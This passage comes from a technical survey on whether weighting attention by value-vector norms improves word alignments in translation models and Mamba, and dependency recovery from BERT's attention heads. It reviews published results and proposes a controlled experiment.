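Using the length of the contribution vector lowers the error by 33 to 41 points, several times the gain in the 2020 transformers. But the comparison is less clean than the one between $\alpha$ and $\|\alpha f(x)\|$, because Mamba-1 has a separate implicit attention matrix for every dimension of its vectors and therefore no single weight per pair of tokens. The contribution vector also includes parts of the block that implicit attention leaves out, such as a gate that scales the output and a convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. Any of these differences could account for much of the improvement.

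The contribution vectors are also approximate, because one of Mamba's activation functions doesn't split exactly into a part for each token. The approximation seems to matter little. Pitorro and Treviso retrained a Mamba-2 model without that function, which makes the split exact, and its error rate was 46%, compared with 47% for the ordinary model.

Length beat distance in three of the four models, and by 9 or 10 points in both versions of Mamba-1. The researchers also tested German–English and French–English sentences from a collection of translated talks. They had no human alignments for these sentences, so they used links from AwesomeAlign, a neural aligner, as the reference. Length beat distance in three of the four models for German and in all four for French. For French, error rates were 69% to 80% for implicit attention, 35% to 48% for length and 38% to 53% for distance. The German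 and French results measure agreement with AwesomeAlign, so any wrong links it produced were treated as correct.

The advantage of distance in the German–English transformer therefore doesn't carry over to Mamba. Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, a task where the right source token is known in advance, and measured how well each score picked out the copied tokens. In Mamba-2, the average precision was 0.86 for length, 0.71 for distance and 0.49 for implicit attention. In Mamba-1, it was 0.41, 0.47 and 0.36. Length and distance both beat implicit attention in each model, but length did better in Mamba-2 and distance did better in Mamba-1.

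Combining layers didn't help with alignment. ALTI-Logit, which follows contributions through all layers to the score of the predicted word, had error rates of 63% to 69% on the human-annotated German–English links. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that single layers may be preferable for alignment. The comparison favors single layers, though, because it uses the best one out of many (the 370M Mamba-1 model has 48).

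### Decoder-only language models

A decoder-only transformer, the usual design for large language models, has no cross-attention. It receives the instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far as one text, and each head's self-attention covers everything up to the current position.

The attention weights on the source words therefore no longer sum to 1. *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) measured this for selected heads of Gemma-4 E4B, an open language model, on 78 test prompts. Of the attention from words in the draft translation, 17% went to the source sentence, 81% to other parts of the prompt and 2% to the rest of the draft. To extract an alignment, one has to know which positions hold the source sentence and take the highest score among only those.

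This restriction removes the instruction, the chat markers and any attention sink at the start of the prompt, all of which could otherwise outrank the source words. Most of norm weighting's gain in the older models apparently came from ranking such tokens lower, so it should have less to correct within a single head. Norm weighting could still change the order of two source words with similar weights, or reduce the influence of heads that add only short vectors.

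Encoder–decoder and decoder-only models also differ in their source vectors. In an encoder–decoder model, every decoder layer attends to the encoder's final output, where each source word's vector can include information from the whole sentence. In a decoder-only model, each layer attends to source vectors that have passed through the same number of layers as the target word's vector, and each one includes information only from that word and the text before it.

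The choice between input-step and output-step reading remains, because each position still receives one word and helps to predict the next.

Large models also have far more heads to choose from. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Alignment Heads* that a small fraction of heads map source tokens to target tokens in every language model they studied. Largely the same heads did this for different language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect. This is better evidence that the models use these heads to translate than agreement with annotators would be.

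To find such heads, Liu and colleagues scored each one by how often its largest attention weight fell on the correct source token. Fuxa and Macháček used the same score, took their reference links from GPT-5-mini, and kept the eight highest-scoring heads for each language pair. Their system translates speech while the speaker is still talking. It drafts a few words, checks which source word each one aligns with, and holds back the rest of the draft as soon as a word aligns too far beyond the speech it has processed.

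For English to German with a short delay, the system had a BLEU score of 28.8, against 22.4 for the shared task organisers' baseline. For English to Chinese it scored 36.0, below the baseline's 40.9. Raw weights from well-chosen heads can evidently support a working system, but BLEU depends on the whole system and is weak evidence of how accurate the individual links are. Fuxa and Macháček record only queries and keys from the selected heads, so their method doesn't use vector lengths.

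Two other studies also use raw attention weights, and neither compares them with norm-weighted scores. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) scores heads by how much attention they give to the source counterpart of the word being generated, and uses another language model to find the corresponding words. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "source heads" that concentrate their attention on source-language tokens. A fair comparison would need to select heads separately for each score, because heads selected for accurate weights need the least correction.

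In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) tested attention heads by changing their outputs instead of using attention scores. They gave a model a prompt with misleading example translations, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much more probable the right next word became. Only 5 to 10 heads stood out. Those that carried the target language were mostly different from those that carried the sentence's meaning. This method accounts for the length and direction of a head's output because it inserts the actual vector into the model. But it tests the head as a whole, so it doesn't show which source word a target word corresponds to.

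Choosing heads is also a problem in multilingual encoder–decoder models. *Practical word alignment using off-the-shelf translation LLMs* (2024), a personal blog post, addresses this for NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages. It cites Kobayashi and colleagues' argument that vector lengths matter, but uses logistic regression on about ten Chinese–English sentence pairs to learn a weight for each head. A fixed weight per head can compensate for a head whose vectors are generally short, but not for one short vector among long ones. The post reports that the learned weights also seemed to work for French and English, but gives no error rates.

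### Dedicated neural aligners

Someone who needs only the links can use a program built for the purpose. SimAlign, for example, compares the vectors that a multilingual model produces for the words of both sentences, without training on translated text. *OTTAWA* (2024) measured SimAlign and a related method, PMIAlign, on six language pairs, using vectors from multilingual BERT:

| Language paired with English | SimAlign | PMIAlign |
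|---|---|---|
| French | 6% | 6% |
| Czech | 12% | 12% |
| German | 19% | 17% |
| Romanian | 34% | 31% |
| Persian | 37% | 32% |
| Hindi | 44% | 39% |

For German and English, both have lower error than the 25.0% that Kobayashi and colleagues got from norms at the input step, and less than half the error of norms at the output step. They also have an advantage over a decoder because they can compare two complete sentences, while a decoder hasn't yet received the rest of the translation. Results for the same aligner range from 6% to 44%, which is a reason not to expect norm weighting to give the same size of gain in other languages as it does for German–English.

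The tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) concludes that attention doesn't replace explicit word alignment, based partly on studies of recurrent models that predate the transformer. *TransAlign* (2025) argues that the encoders of translation models are strong word aligners too, which would make it unnecessary to read links from the decoder's attention. But the gap between attention and dedicated aligners can be small. Chen and colleagues merged links from raw weights, without correcting for vector length, and got an error rate of 17.9% for German and English, which is within the range of the two neural aligners in the table.

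## Dependencies read from BERT's raw attention weights

The second test of norm weighting is how well it identifies syntactic dependencies. The baseline scores come from the two 2019 studies of BERT's raw attention weights, which had already excluded [CLS] and [SEP], the tokens on which weights and norms disagree most.

### Heads that track one relation

Clark and colleagues tested BERT-base on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text. For each grammatical relation, they reported the most accurate of the 144 heads. Htut and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, using an English treebank of 1,000 sentences from news and Wikipedia. The baseline in the table always chooses the word at the best fixed offset for the relation:

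| Relation | Best head, BERT-base | Baseline | Best head, BERT-large | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3% | 51.7% | 96.3% | 56.7% |
| Direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% | 86.4% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its noun | 76.3% | 34.6% | 88.8% | 38.7% |
| Auxiliary verb | 81.1% | 71.5% | 81.0% | 55.5% |
| Adjective | 75.6% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Subject | 58.5% | 45.5% | 60.7% | 40.4% |

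The two studies agree closely on determiners, direct objects and subjects, even though they used different models, texts and annotation schemes, and only Clark and colleagues took direction into account. The margin over the baseline is more informative than the accuracy. It is about 46 points for direct objects in both studies, but only 5 to 7 for adjectives. For nouns that modify other nouns, Clark and colleagues' best head scored 70.4%, while always choosing the next word to the right scored 70.2%.

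Choosing the best of hundreds of heads after seeing their scores inflates the results somewhat. The effect is probably small, because Htut and colleagues chose heads the same way from a BERT-large with random weights, and the best ones scored only 11% to 22%.

Some apparent errors come from the annotation scheme. In a phrase with a possessive *'s*, the treebank links the word before the *'s* to the noun that follows, but the best attention head for possessives links the *'s* instead. Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, which contributes to the head's accuracy of 80.5%.

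English has fairly rigid word order, so attention heads that seem to track its grammar might be following position more than grammar. *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested this with multilingual BERT on 18 languages. A single head linked 60% of English subjects to their verbs and 52% of Hindi ones. A baseline that always picks the word at the best fixed offset found 39% in English. It found only 10% in Hindi, where the object often stands between subject and verb, so position alone can't explain the head's result in Hindi.

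### Whole sentences

No single head comes close to parsing a sentence. The best one that Clark and colleagues found had a UAS of 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word to the right. This is unsurprising if different heads track different relations, so they also trained a classifier to combine all the heads. If $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$, the probability that word $i$ governs word $j$ is

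$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k} \big(w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\big)\Big),$$

where the classifier learns $w_k$ and $u_k$ from the treebank. A second version lets these multipliers depend on the two words, represented by GloVe vectors (fixed vectors based on which words occur together):

| Information given to the classifier | UAS |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 61% |
| Attention weights and word vectors | 77% |
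| Word vectors and distance, no attention | 58% |
| Word vectors and attention from a mostly untrained BERT | 30% |

Clark and colleagues take the 77% as evidence that BERT's attention contains a fairly thorough representation of English syntax. The 30% for the mostly untrained model supports this, because the classifier can't learn to parse from arbitrary attention. But attention weights alone beat word vectors and distance by only 3 points, so the 77% depends on both attention and word identity.

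The 77% is also a poor reference point for norm weighting. In the version with word vectors, the multiplier depends on the word that receives attention, so the classifier can learn, for example, to discount a head's attention to commas. Norm weighting makes the same kind of correction without training. A fair comparison would retrain the classifier on weighted norms.

Htut and colleagues instead extracted trees from one head at a time, without training. They took each sentence's root from the treebank, drew links from the attending word to the attended word, and searched for the tree with the largest total weight. The best trees usually beat a baseline that links each word to its neighbour, but not by much, and the baseline was not given the root. They conclude that some BERT heads specialise in individual relations but that no single head captures the syntax of whole sentences. They add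 that attention weights may reflect little of the syntactic knowledge that other methods had found in BERT.

Norm weighting affects these trees less directly than it affects the highest-weight rule. Every word except the root has exactly one link leading to it. All the possible links to word $j$ have the same factor $\|f(x_j)\|$, because $j$ is the word that receives attention, so within a single head

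$$\operatorname*{argmax}_i \; \alpha_{ij}\|f(x_j)\| = \operatorname*{argmax}_i \; \alpha_{ij}.$$

The lengths matter only when these best links form a loop, for example because two words attend strongly to each other. The algorithm must then compare links to different words to decide which link to replace.

Ravishankar and colleagues got somewhat better trees. Their best head for English had a UUAS of 47%, compared with 36% for linking every pair of neighbouring words. The margin averaged about 6 points over the 18 languages and ranged from 1 point in French, Italian and Chinese to 13 in Czech and German. They scored each link by $\alpha_{ij}\alpha_{ji}$, which is high only if the two words attend to each other. Replacing the weights with weighted norms would multiply this score by $\|f(x_i)\|\,\|f(x_j)\|$, raising it most for links between two words with long vectors. Norm weighting could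 therefore change these trees even without a loop.

They also trained multilingual BERT to parse and then extracted trees from its attention again. The best English score rose from 47% to 71%. When they trained only the value matrices and froze BERT's other parameters, the score still reached 64%, close to the 65% from training only the query and key matrices. The 64% is surprising because a layer's value matrices don't directly affect its own attention weights and can change only the vectors that later layers receive. Part of what the model learned about syntax was therefore stored in the matrices that determine $f(x)$, which raw weights leave out. The researchers computed these scores on the training sentences, so the scores show what attention can learn to represent but don't measure how well it would parse new text.

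### Tokens removed before choosing the highest weight

The studies remove different tokens, and not all of them give every detail:

| Study | [CLS] and [SEP] | Punctuation | The word itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | ignored | no removal mentioned | excluded |
| Htut and colleagues | removed | kept | no removal mentioned |
| Ravishankar and colleagues | removed | no removal mentioned | impossible in a tree |

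BERT still processes the special tokens in all three studies. According to the documentation for Clark and colleagues' code, *attention analysis*, the program adds [CLS] and [SEP] before it runs the model. The researchers then ignore these tokens in the resulting table of weights, which leaves the order of the other words unchanged.

BERT gives large weights to short vectors mainly at special tokens and punctuation, so removing [CLS] and [SEP] already eliminates many of the weights that norm weighting would reduce.

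The gain from this part of the correction may have been small anyway. Clark and colleagues report that ignoring the special tokens made little difference to accuracy for most heads. If norm weighting only pushed [SEP] out of first place, it would select the same word as removing [SEP] does, so accuracy would change just as little. In translation, however, masking the last two source tokens helped considerably. The "no-op" reading could explain the small effect in BERT. If words attend to [SEP] mainly when a head's relation doesn't apply to them, the word with the next-highest weight will usually be wrong too.

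Norm weighting has more errors to correct when punctuation is kept in the evaluation. Htut and colleagues must have kept it, because they also scored the links between punctuation marks and their governors (40.5%, against a baseline of 18.6%). A comma could therefore receive more of a word's attention than the word's real governor does. This is most likely in BERT's deep layers, where Clark and colleagues found that heads often attend to periods and commas. The best heads they list are all in layers 4 to 9 of 12. Attention to punctuation might be hiding correct links in the last three layers, or those layers might contain no heads that track dependencies well. Removing punctuation would be an easy way to find out, and would also separate its effect from the effect of differences in vector length between ordinary words.

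A word's attention to itself probably matters less, because Clark and colleagues found that most heads put little attention on the current word. Htut and colleagues' rule takes the highest weight in a word's row without explicitly excluding the word itself, which would always be a wrong choice.

### Raw weights since 2019

Researchers kept using raw weights to measure syntax after the case for norms appeared in 2020. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tracked a raw-weight score through BERT's training. For each word, the method scores every other word by the larger of the two attention weights between the pair, then picks the word with the highest score. It uses the most accurate attention head for each dependency relation and reports the share of all links found. The paper calls this share UAS, but choosing the attention head requires knowing the relation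 first, so the figures aren't comparable with the 34.5% for a single head or the 77% for the trained classifier.

The score rose abruptly during training. Soon afterwards, the models improved at BLiMP, a test in which a model has to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair of similar ones. To test whether the attention pattern was necessary for this improvement, Chen and colleagues trained other models with a penalty on attention between grammatically linked words. These models didn't develop the more complex grammatical abilities.

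This is stronger evidence than agreement with a treebank that the weights matter, because the researchers changed the weights and the models' grammar got worse. However, rewarding the same attention made the final models worse, and penalizing it for only the first 3,000 steps made them better for a time, so more attention between linked words is not always an improvement. The penalty also applies only to weights, so a model could in principle make up for a smaller weight with a longer vector.

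Researchers still used raw weights in 2025 and 2026. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) cites both 2019 studies as evidence that attention heads specialise in syntactic relations. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied the best-head score to GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of decoder-only models. They found that the models' predictions fit human reading times best at about the point in training when syntactic heads emerge. They then switched off individual heads to test whether the syntactic ones caused the later decline in fit, but the results were mixed.

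Norm weighting might correct more errors in decoder-only models than in BERT. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention sink is the first token of the text. If GPT-2 and Pythia have the same kind of sink, removing special tokens won't remove it when the text starts with an ordinary word. That word could then score higher than another word's real governor, unless researchers remove it separately or use a score that accounts for its short vector.

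*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (Yang, Getz and Wilcox, 2026) adapts Aoyama and Wilcox's method to look for heads that attend to function words, such as determiners and prepositions. In small GPT-2 models trained on normal English, a few heads accounted for most of this attention. The attention was spread over more heads in models trained on text altered so that function words no longer predicted the structure around them. Function words are very common, and common words tend to have shorter vectors in BERT. If the same holds in GPT-2, function words with large weights may contribute less to a head's output than those weights suggest.

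A high weight on the right word also doesn't prove that a model relies on that head. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, examined four heads in GPT-2 small that an earlier study had selected because their largest weight at a verb often fell on its subject. Their 48 test sentences began with phrases like *The flower by the bed is*, where *blooming* fits the subject, *flower*, and *made* fits the other noun, *bed*. They forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun and measured which continuation the model preferred, on a scale from 0 (it treats *bed* as the subject) to 1 (it treats *flower* as the subject).

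The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the real subject. Timkey and Linzen also compared the four subject–verb heads with random sets of four other heads. On this scale, the difference between attending to the subject and attending to the wrong noun wasn't significantly larger for these heads, but it was significantly larger when they measured the effect on the probabilities of all possible next words.

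The authors suggest that information about the subject may also reach the prediction by other routes. Alternatively, some of the four heads may add only short vectors, in which case redirecting their attention would change little. Selecting heads by raw weight can't rule this out.

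## Dependencies and agreement in BERT after correction

Neither of the papers that introduced and extended norm weighting scored dependencies against a treebank. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues used norms to re-examine BERT's attention to special tokens and to words of different frequency, and compared their scores with human annotation only for translation. In their 2021 paper, they measured how much of a token's new vector comes from context, and how that share relates to word frequency. A workshop version, *Self-Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020), claims that norms agree better with "linguistic intuitions" than weights do. This claim is about how much informative and uninformative words contribute, not whether a word's top-scoring partner is its governor.

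*Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on dependencies. In both BERT and RoBERTa, norm-weighted scores recovered about 3 percentage points more of the correct links than raw weights did. But special tokens were apparently still included as candidates for links. Dependency studies usually remove them, and the difference may not hold when they do.

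### A direct comparison of weights and norms

Ma and colleagues start from a governor and predict which word depends on it. They score the other words by attention weight or by weighted norm, and count a prediction as correct if the true dependent scores in the top three. They allow three guesses because the highest weight often falls on [SEP] or a punctuation mark.

The test covers subjects, objects, nominal modifiers and adverbial modifiers in an English treebank. It also covers coreference, which isn't a dependency but a relation between two expressions for the same thing. Another language model, rather than annotators, produced the coreference labels. For each score, Ma and colleagues took the five best heads for each relation and averaged their accuracy over heads and relations.

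They also altered the sentences in three ways. In one version, they replaced the dependent with a word of the same part of speech that rarely occurs with that governor. In another, they made the pair ungrammatical, for instance by changing *introduced* to *introduction*. In the third, they paired the governor with a random unrelated word and labelled that pair as the link. A score that tracks grammar should give few links in the last two versions.

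| Sentences | BERT, weights | BERT, norms | RoBERTa, weights | RoBERTa, norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% | 56.9% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Unusual dependent | 41.4% | 40.3% | 37.1% | 42.5% |
| Ungrammatical pair | 67.8% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 66.6% |
| Unrelated pair | 18.2% | 17.5% | 18.6% | 19.7% |

On the original sentences, norms kept their lead over raw weights when the heads were chosen differently. Ma and colleagues repeated the test with seven other selections, which penalised heads that scored well on altered sentences or on a random control. Across all eight selections, the lead was 2.9 to 3.7 points in BERT and 3.3 to 4.8 points in RoBERTa.

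It is less clear whether the extra links reflect grammar. In BERT, norm-weighted scores outperform raw weights by almost as much when the pair is ungrammatical (2.5 points) as when it is intact (2.9). They do not consistently outperform raw weights on unrelated pairs, so they don't simply produce more hits for any two words. One explanation is that norm weighting favours content words, which are often the right answer for these relations whether or not the sentence is well formed. However, the ungrammatical sentences are a harsh test because the rest of the sentence still suggests the original link.

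In another method of finding the dependent, Ma and colleagues masked the governor and picked the words whose attention changed the most. In BERT, this found 51.7% of the dependents with weights but only 46.5% with norms. In RoBERTa, norms were slightly ahead (57.8% against 56.7%). Norms also led by 4.3 points when BERT was tested on sentences with unusual dependents. These reversals make it hard to treat 3 points as a general estimate of how much vector lengths help.

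The paper describes the direction of the main test inconsistently. According to one passage, the predicted dependent is the word that puts the most attention on the governor. All candidates then share the governor's vector length, so norm weighting can't change their order within a head, with a minor exception for governors that the tokenizer splits into pieces. The 3-point difference suggests that Ma and colleagues instead used the governor's attention to the other words, which is a possible reading of another passage. The candidates' vectors then have different lengths, so norms can reorder them.

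The comparison also falls short of scoring the same heads both ways, because each score had its own five best heads. The choice of heads matters more for some relations than for others. Ma and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by accuracy, once with weights and once with norms, and computed the rank correlation:

| Relation | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Object | 0.61 | 0.91 |
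| Nominal modifier | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Adverbial modifier | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Coreference | 0.99 | 0.99 |

According to the paper's text, all correlations between methods are below 0.38 for BERT. This can only refer to comparisons between the main method and the masking method, since the values above come from the paper's own figure. For subjects and nominal modifiers, a researcher would identify almost the same heads with either score. For objects in BERT, the rankings differ noticeably, but the correlation covers all 144 heads, including the many that are useless for the relation, so the few good heads could still be the same.

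### Effective attention

Another correction removes the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output. Suppose three tokens have the one-entry value vectors (1), (2) and (3). Weights of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) both give an output of 2.1, although the highest weight is on the second token in the first case and on the third token in the other.

If $A$ is the matrix of weights and $V$ the matrix of value vectors, the weights split into two parts:

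$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel}V = 0, \qquad AV = A^{\perp}V .$$

The part $A^{\perp}$ is called effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0.15, 0.30, 0.45), which is highest for the third token. Weighted norms can differ even when the outputs are equal. Here they are (0.2, 1.0, 0.9) for one set of weights, highest for the second token, and (0.4, 0.2, 1.5) for the other, highest for the third.

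Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared effective attention with raw attention in BERT-base fine-tuned on five English tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting paraphrases. They used a classifier from earlier work to sort attention maps by visual pattern. Vertical stripes mean that many words attend to the same token, usually a special one. In four of the tasks, these stripes appeared in 37% to 47% of raw attention maps but in 9% to 17% of effective attention maps. In the sentiment task, the shares were closer, at 17.6% for raw attention and 15.4% for effective attention.

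They also found that in last-layer attention from [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation lost much of their prominence, while nouns, verbs and pronouns gained. Attention to [CLS] hardly changed. This differs from the norm-based results of Kobayashi and colleagues, who found small contributions from [CLS] as well as from [SEP].

These results don't measure dependencies directly. Under the classification scheme, the pattern most likely to capture linguistic features is an irregular one without stripes or blocks, and it didn't become more common overall. Its share stayed within 5 points of its raw value in four tasks and fell by 11 in the fifth. Most of the increase was in blocks, where words attend mainly to others in the same passage. The classifier was trained on raw attention maps, so it may also misclassify effective attention, which can contain negative numbers.

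Effective attention would make little difference to most treebank tests. Weights can cancel in this way only if the value vectors are linearly dependent. This is guaranteed when a sequence has more tokens than the vectors have dimensions. BERT's heads use 64 dimensions, and most newspaper sentences have fewer than 64 tokens. For those sentences, effective attention will normally equal raw attention, while weighted norms can still differ from it.

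### Gradients within a head and back to the words

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, compared attention weights with gradients in BERT-base. They used 1,800 short texts from a dataset of sentence pairs and kept each to at most 64 tokens to avoid the cancellation problem. Their score for a token is the size of the derivative of the head's output with respect to that token's vector, divided by the total over all tokens:

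$$c_{ij} = \frac{\big\| \partial o_i / \partial x_j \big\|}{\sum_k \big\| \partial o_i / \partial x_k \big\|} .$$

Here $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$ before the output matrix. The score matched the attention weights closely. The Pearson correlation was above 0.85 in 90% of the heads, and the rank correlation was above 0.95 in 75% of them.

This match is largely built into the formula, so it is not good evidence that vector lengths don't matter. With the attention weights held fixed, the output is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}(x_jW_V + b_V)$, and its derivative with respect to $x_j$ is $\alpha_{ij}W_V$. Since $W_V$ is the same for every token, it cancels from the fraction and leaves exactly $\alpha_{ij}$. The actual scores differ from $\alpha_{ij}$ only because changing a token's vector also changes the attention weights. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change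 in a vector, whereas a weighted norm measures how much the vector adds to the output. A token with a near-zero value vector can therefore have a small norm and a large gradient.

The same method gave different results when Pascual and colleagues traced a head's output back to the original words. After only four layers, the Pearson correlation with attention was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median correlation was below 0.25.

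As in a translation model's encoder, the vector at each position contains more information about other words in later layers. A link from *children* to *fed* in layer 8 therefore connects positions more than words, and norm weighting doesn't correct this.

Pascual and colleagues also found that heads attending to [SEP] draw on words throughout the text, and concluded that BERT stores general context in that token. This can be consistent with the idea that attention to [SEP] does very little, because their scores always sum to 1 and so show where a head's output comes from but not how large it is. The vector a head takes from [SEP] can be very small and still contain traces of many words.

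### Agreement and value zeroing

Grammatical agreement is a narrower test than a treebank. In *The keys to the cabinet are here*, the plural *keys* determines the form *are*, so a good score should link *are* to *keys* rather than to the nearer noun *cabinet*.

Value zeroing, a score from 2023, has been applied to such cases alongside weights and norms. It sets token $j$'s value vectors to zero in every head of a layer, leaves the attention weights as they are, and compares the layer's output at position $i$ before and after:

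$$z_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i,\; \tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j}\big).$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal output and $\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j}$ is the output without $j$'s values. The score is closely related to weighted norms because zeroing the values removes $\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)$ from the attention output, and the length of that vector is the norm-based score for the layer. The change then passes through the residual connection, the normalization and the feed-forward network, and value zeroing measures how much it changes the direction of the final vector.

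Value zeroing's developers report that it did better than other scores in tests that included linguistic cues. Success on agreement wouldn't establish a gain for dependencies in general, because agreement involves only a few relations. Any advantage for value zeroing could also come from the parts of the layer that norms leave out.

Raw weights can also give better results on agreement without any correction for length. Jian and Reddy (2022), in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, assume that a grammatical link between two words should remain when another word of the same kind replaces one of them. In *the kids run in a park*, for example, *girls* can replace *kids* without changing the structure. They had BERT suggest replacements for each word, averaged the attention weights over the resulting sentences, and extracted the tree with the largest total weight.

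Averaging reduces the influence of links that depend on the meaning of particular words. On sentences where other words separate the subject from its verb, the method recovered 79.5% of the subject–verb links, compared with 8.9% for an earlier unsupervised method. On ordinary text, accuracy rose with the number of replacements. Reducing noise can therefore recover some of the syntactic information that seems to be missing from raw weights, so a norm-based method would need to be compared with averaged weights as well as single-sentence weights.

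### Why the correction might change little

Most dependency studies remove [CLS] and [SEP], where weights and norms disagree most. Take an invented head that attends from verbs to their objects, and the sentence *The children fed the ducks.* These are its scores for *fed*:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.090 |
| period | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
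| [CLS] | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.056 |
| *ducks* | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.132 |
| *children* | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.080 |

*Ducks* ranks first by norm but fourth by weight, so ranking by weight would miss it even with the three guesses that Ma and colleagues allow. If the special tokens and the period are removed, *ducks* ranks first by weight too, and norm weighting no longer improves its rank. Cases like this could account for much of the 3-point lead in Ma and colleagues' test.

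The vectors of ordinary words differ only modestly in length, and these differences are almost unrelated to the attention weights. When a head gives one word a clearly larger weight than the others, including the norms should therefore rarely change which word scores highest.

The best heads also leave limited room for improvement. The head that Clark and colleagues found for determiners was already right 94.3% of the time, so weighting by norms could add at most 5.7 points. For direct objects, the limit is 13.2 points. Both heads beat their positional baselines by more than 40 points, so the finding that some heads specialise in particular relations would hold even if norms changed these accuracies by several points.

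### Why it might still change some links

When two words have similar attention weights, their vector lengths can determine which one scores higher, even if the lengths are unrelated to the weights. Heads that spread their attention widely have many such pairs.

The lengths also favour some kinds of words over others. Common words tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones, so links pointing to determiners and prepositions should lose ground to links pointing to nouns and verbs. In *She waited for the train*, suppose a head gives these scores for *train* after the special tokens have been removed:

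| Word | Attention weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *for* | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.280 |
| *waited* | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.330 |
| *the* | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.105 |

The weights link *train* to *for*, and the norms link it to *waited*. Whether this change counts as an improvement or an error depends on the treebank's annotation scheme. Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme, makes *waited* the governor of *train* and treats *for* as a dependent of the noun. A variant, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, makes *for* the governor of *train*.

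Jian and Reddy found that the trees from their averaged weights fit better with the scheme that treats function words as heads. If raw weights lean towards prepositions and auxiliaries, norm weighting would probably shift the links back towards content words. It could then appear to improve BERT's grammar on a standard treebank only because the links match that treebank's conventions more closely.

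The effect should also depend on the direction of the test. When the test uses the dependent's attention to find its governor, it has to identify a noun from a determiner's attention, and the longer vectors for nouns should help. When it uses the governor's attention to find its dependents, it has to identify *the* from the noun's attention, and the short vector for *the* makes this harder. Ma and colleagues' averages can't show such a trade-off because none of their five relations isolates determiners, prepositions or auxiliary verbs.

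Norm weighting is unlikely to overturn the finding that BERT has specialised heads, but it could raise or lower accuracy on individual relations by a few points. This inference is based on the measured lengths and one comparison with different removals. It is least certain for heads with diffuse attention and for relations involving function words.

### An experiment that would decide it

The missing experiment is straightforward. It would score the same treebank sentences by $\alpha_{ij}$ and by $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$ for all 144 heads of BERT-base, and report both accuracies for each head, relation and direction. The raw-weight test that Chen and colleagues ran on 1,000 Wall Street Journal documents already contains most of the procedure, but its reference links were "silver labels", which are less reliable than links checked by annotators.

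The removals need to be the same for both scores, and varying them would show where any gain comes from:

| Tokens removed | Possible sources of a difference |
|---|---|
| None | special tokens, punctuation and ordinary words |
| [CLS] and [SEP] | punctuation and ordinary words |
| [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation | ordinary words only |

If norm weighting's lead disappears in the second row, it would only have had the same effect as the usual removal of special tokens. If the lead disappears in the third, removing punctuation would have been enough. Only a lead that remains in the third row would support the stronger claim that the lengths of ordinary words' vectors help identify syntax.

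Accuracy alone could hide large changes. The results should therefore include the number of links that norms correct and the number that they break, since

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{links corrected} - \text{links broken}}{\text{all links tested}} .$$

If switching from raw weights to norm-weighted scores corrects 60 of 1,000 links and makes 55 others wrong, accuracy rises by only half a percentage point, even though more than a tenth of the links have changed between right and wrong. The same counts can also be used in a paired significance test, which is more sensitive than comparing two separate averages.

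Choosing heads by raw weight alone would put norms at a disadvantage. But if heads are chosen separately for each score, as in Ma and colleagues' test, a difference in results may come from the choice of heads. To separate the effect of the heads from that of the score, one could use each score to choose a set of heads on half of the sentences, then test both sets with both scores on the other half.

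Another useful control would replace each vector's length with the average length for that word in that head. If the averages work as well as the actual lengths, norm weighting mainly corrects for word identity, much like a penalty on common words. If the actual lengths do better, they contain information about the particular sentence. Running the whole test under both annotation schemes would show whether any gain remains when prepositions and auxiliaries become governors.

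The same data could be used to test whole dependency trees. *More Room for Language* (2024) still extracts these trees from raw attention weights, using the method of Ravishankar and colleagues. Replacing those weights with weighted norms would require no new training or annotation.
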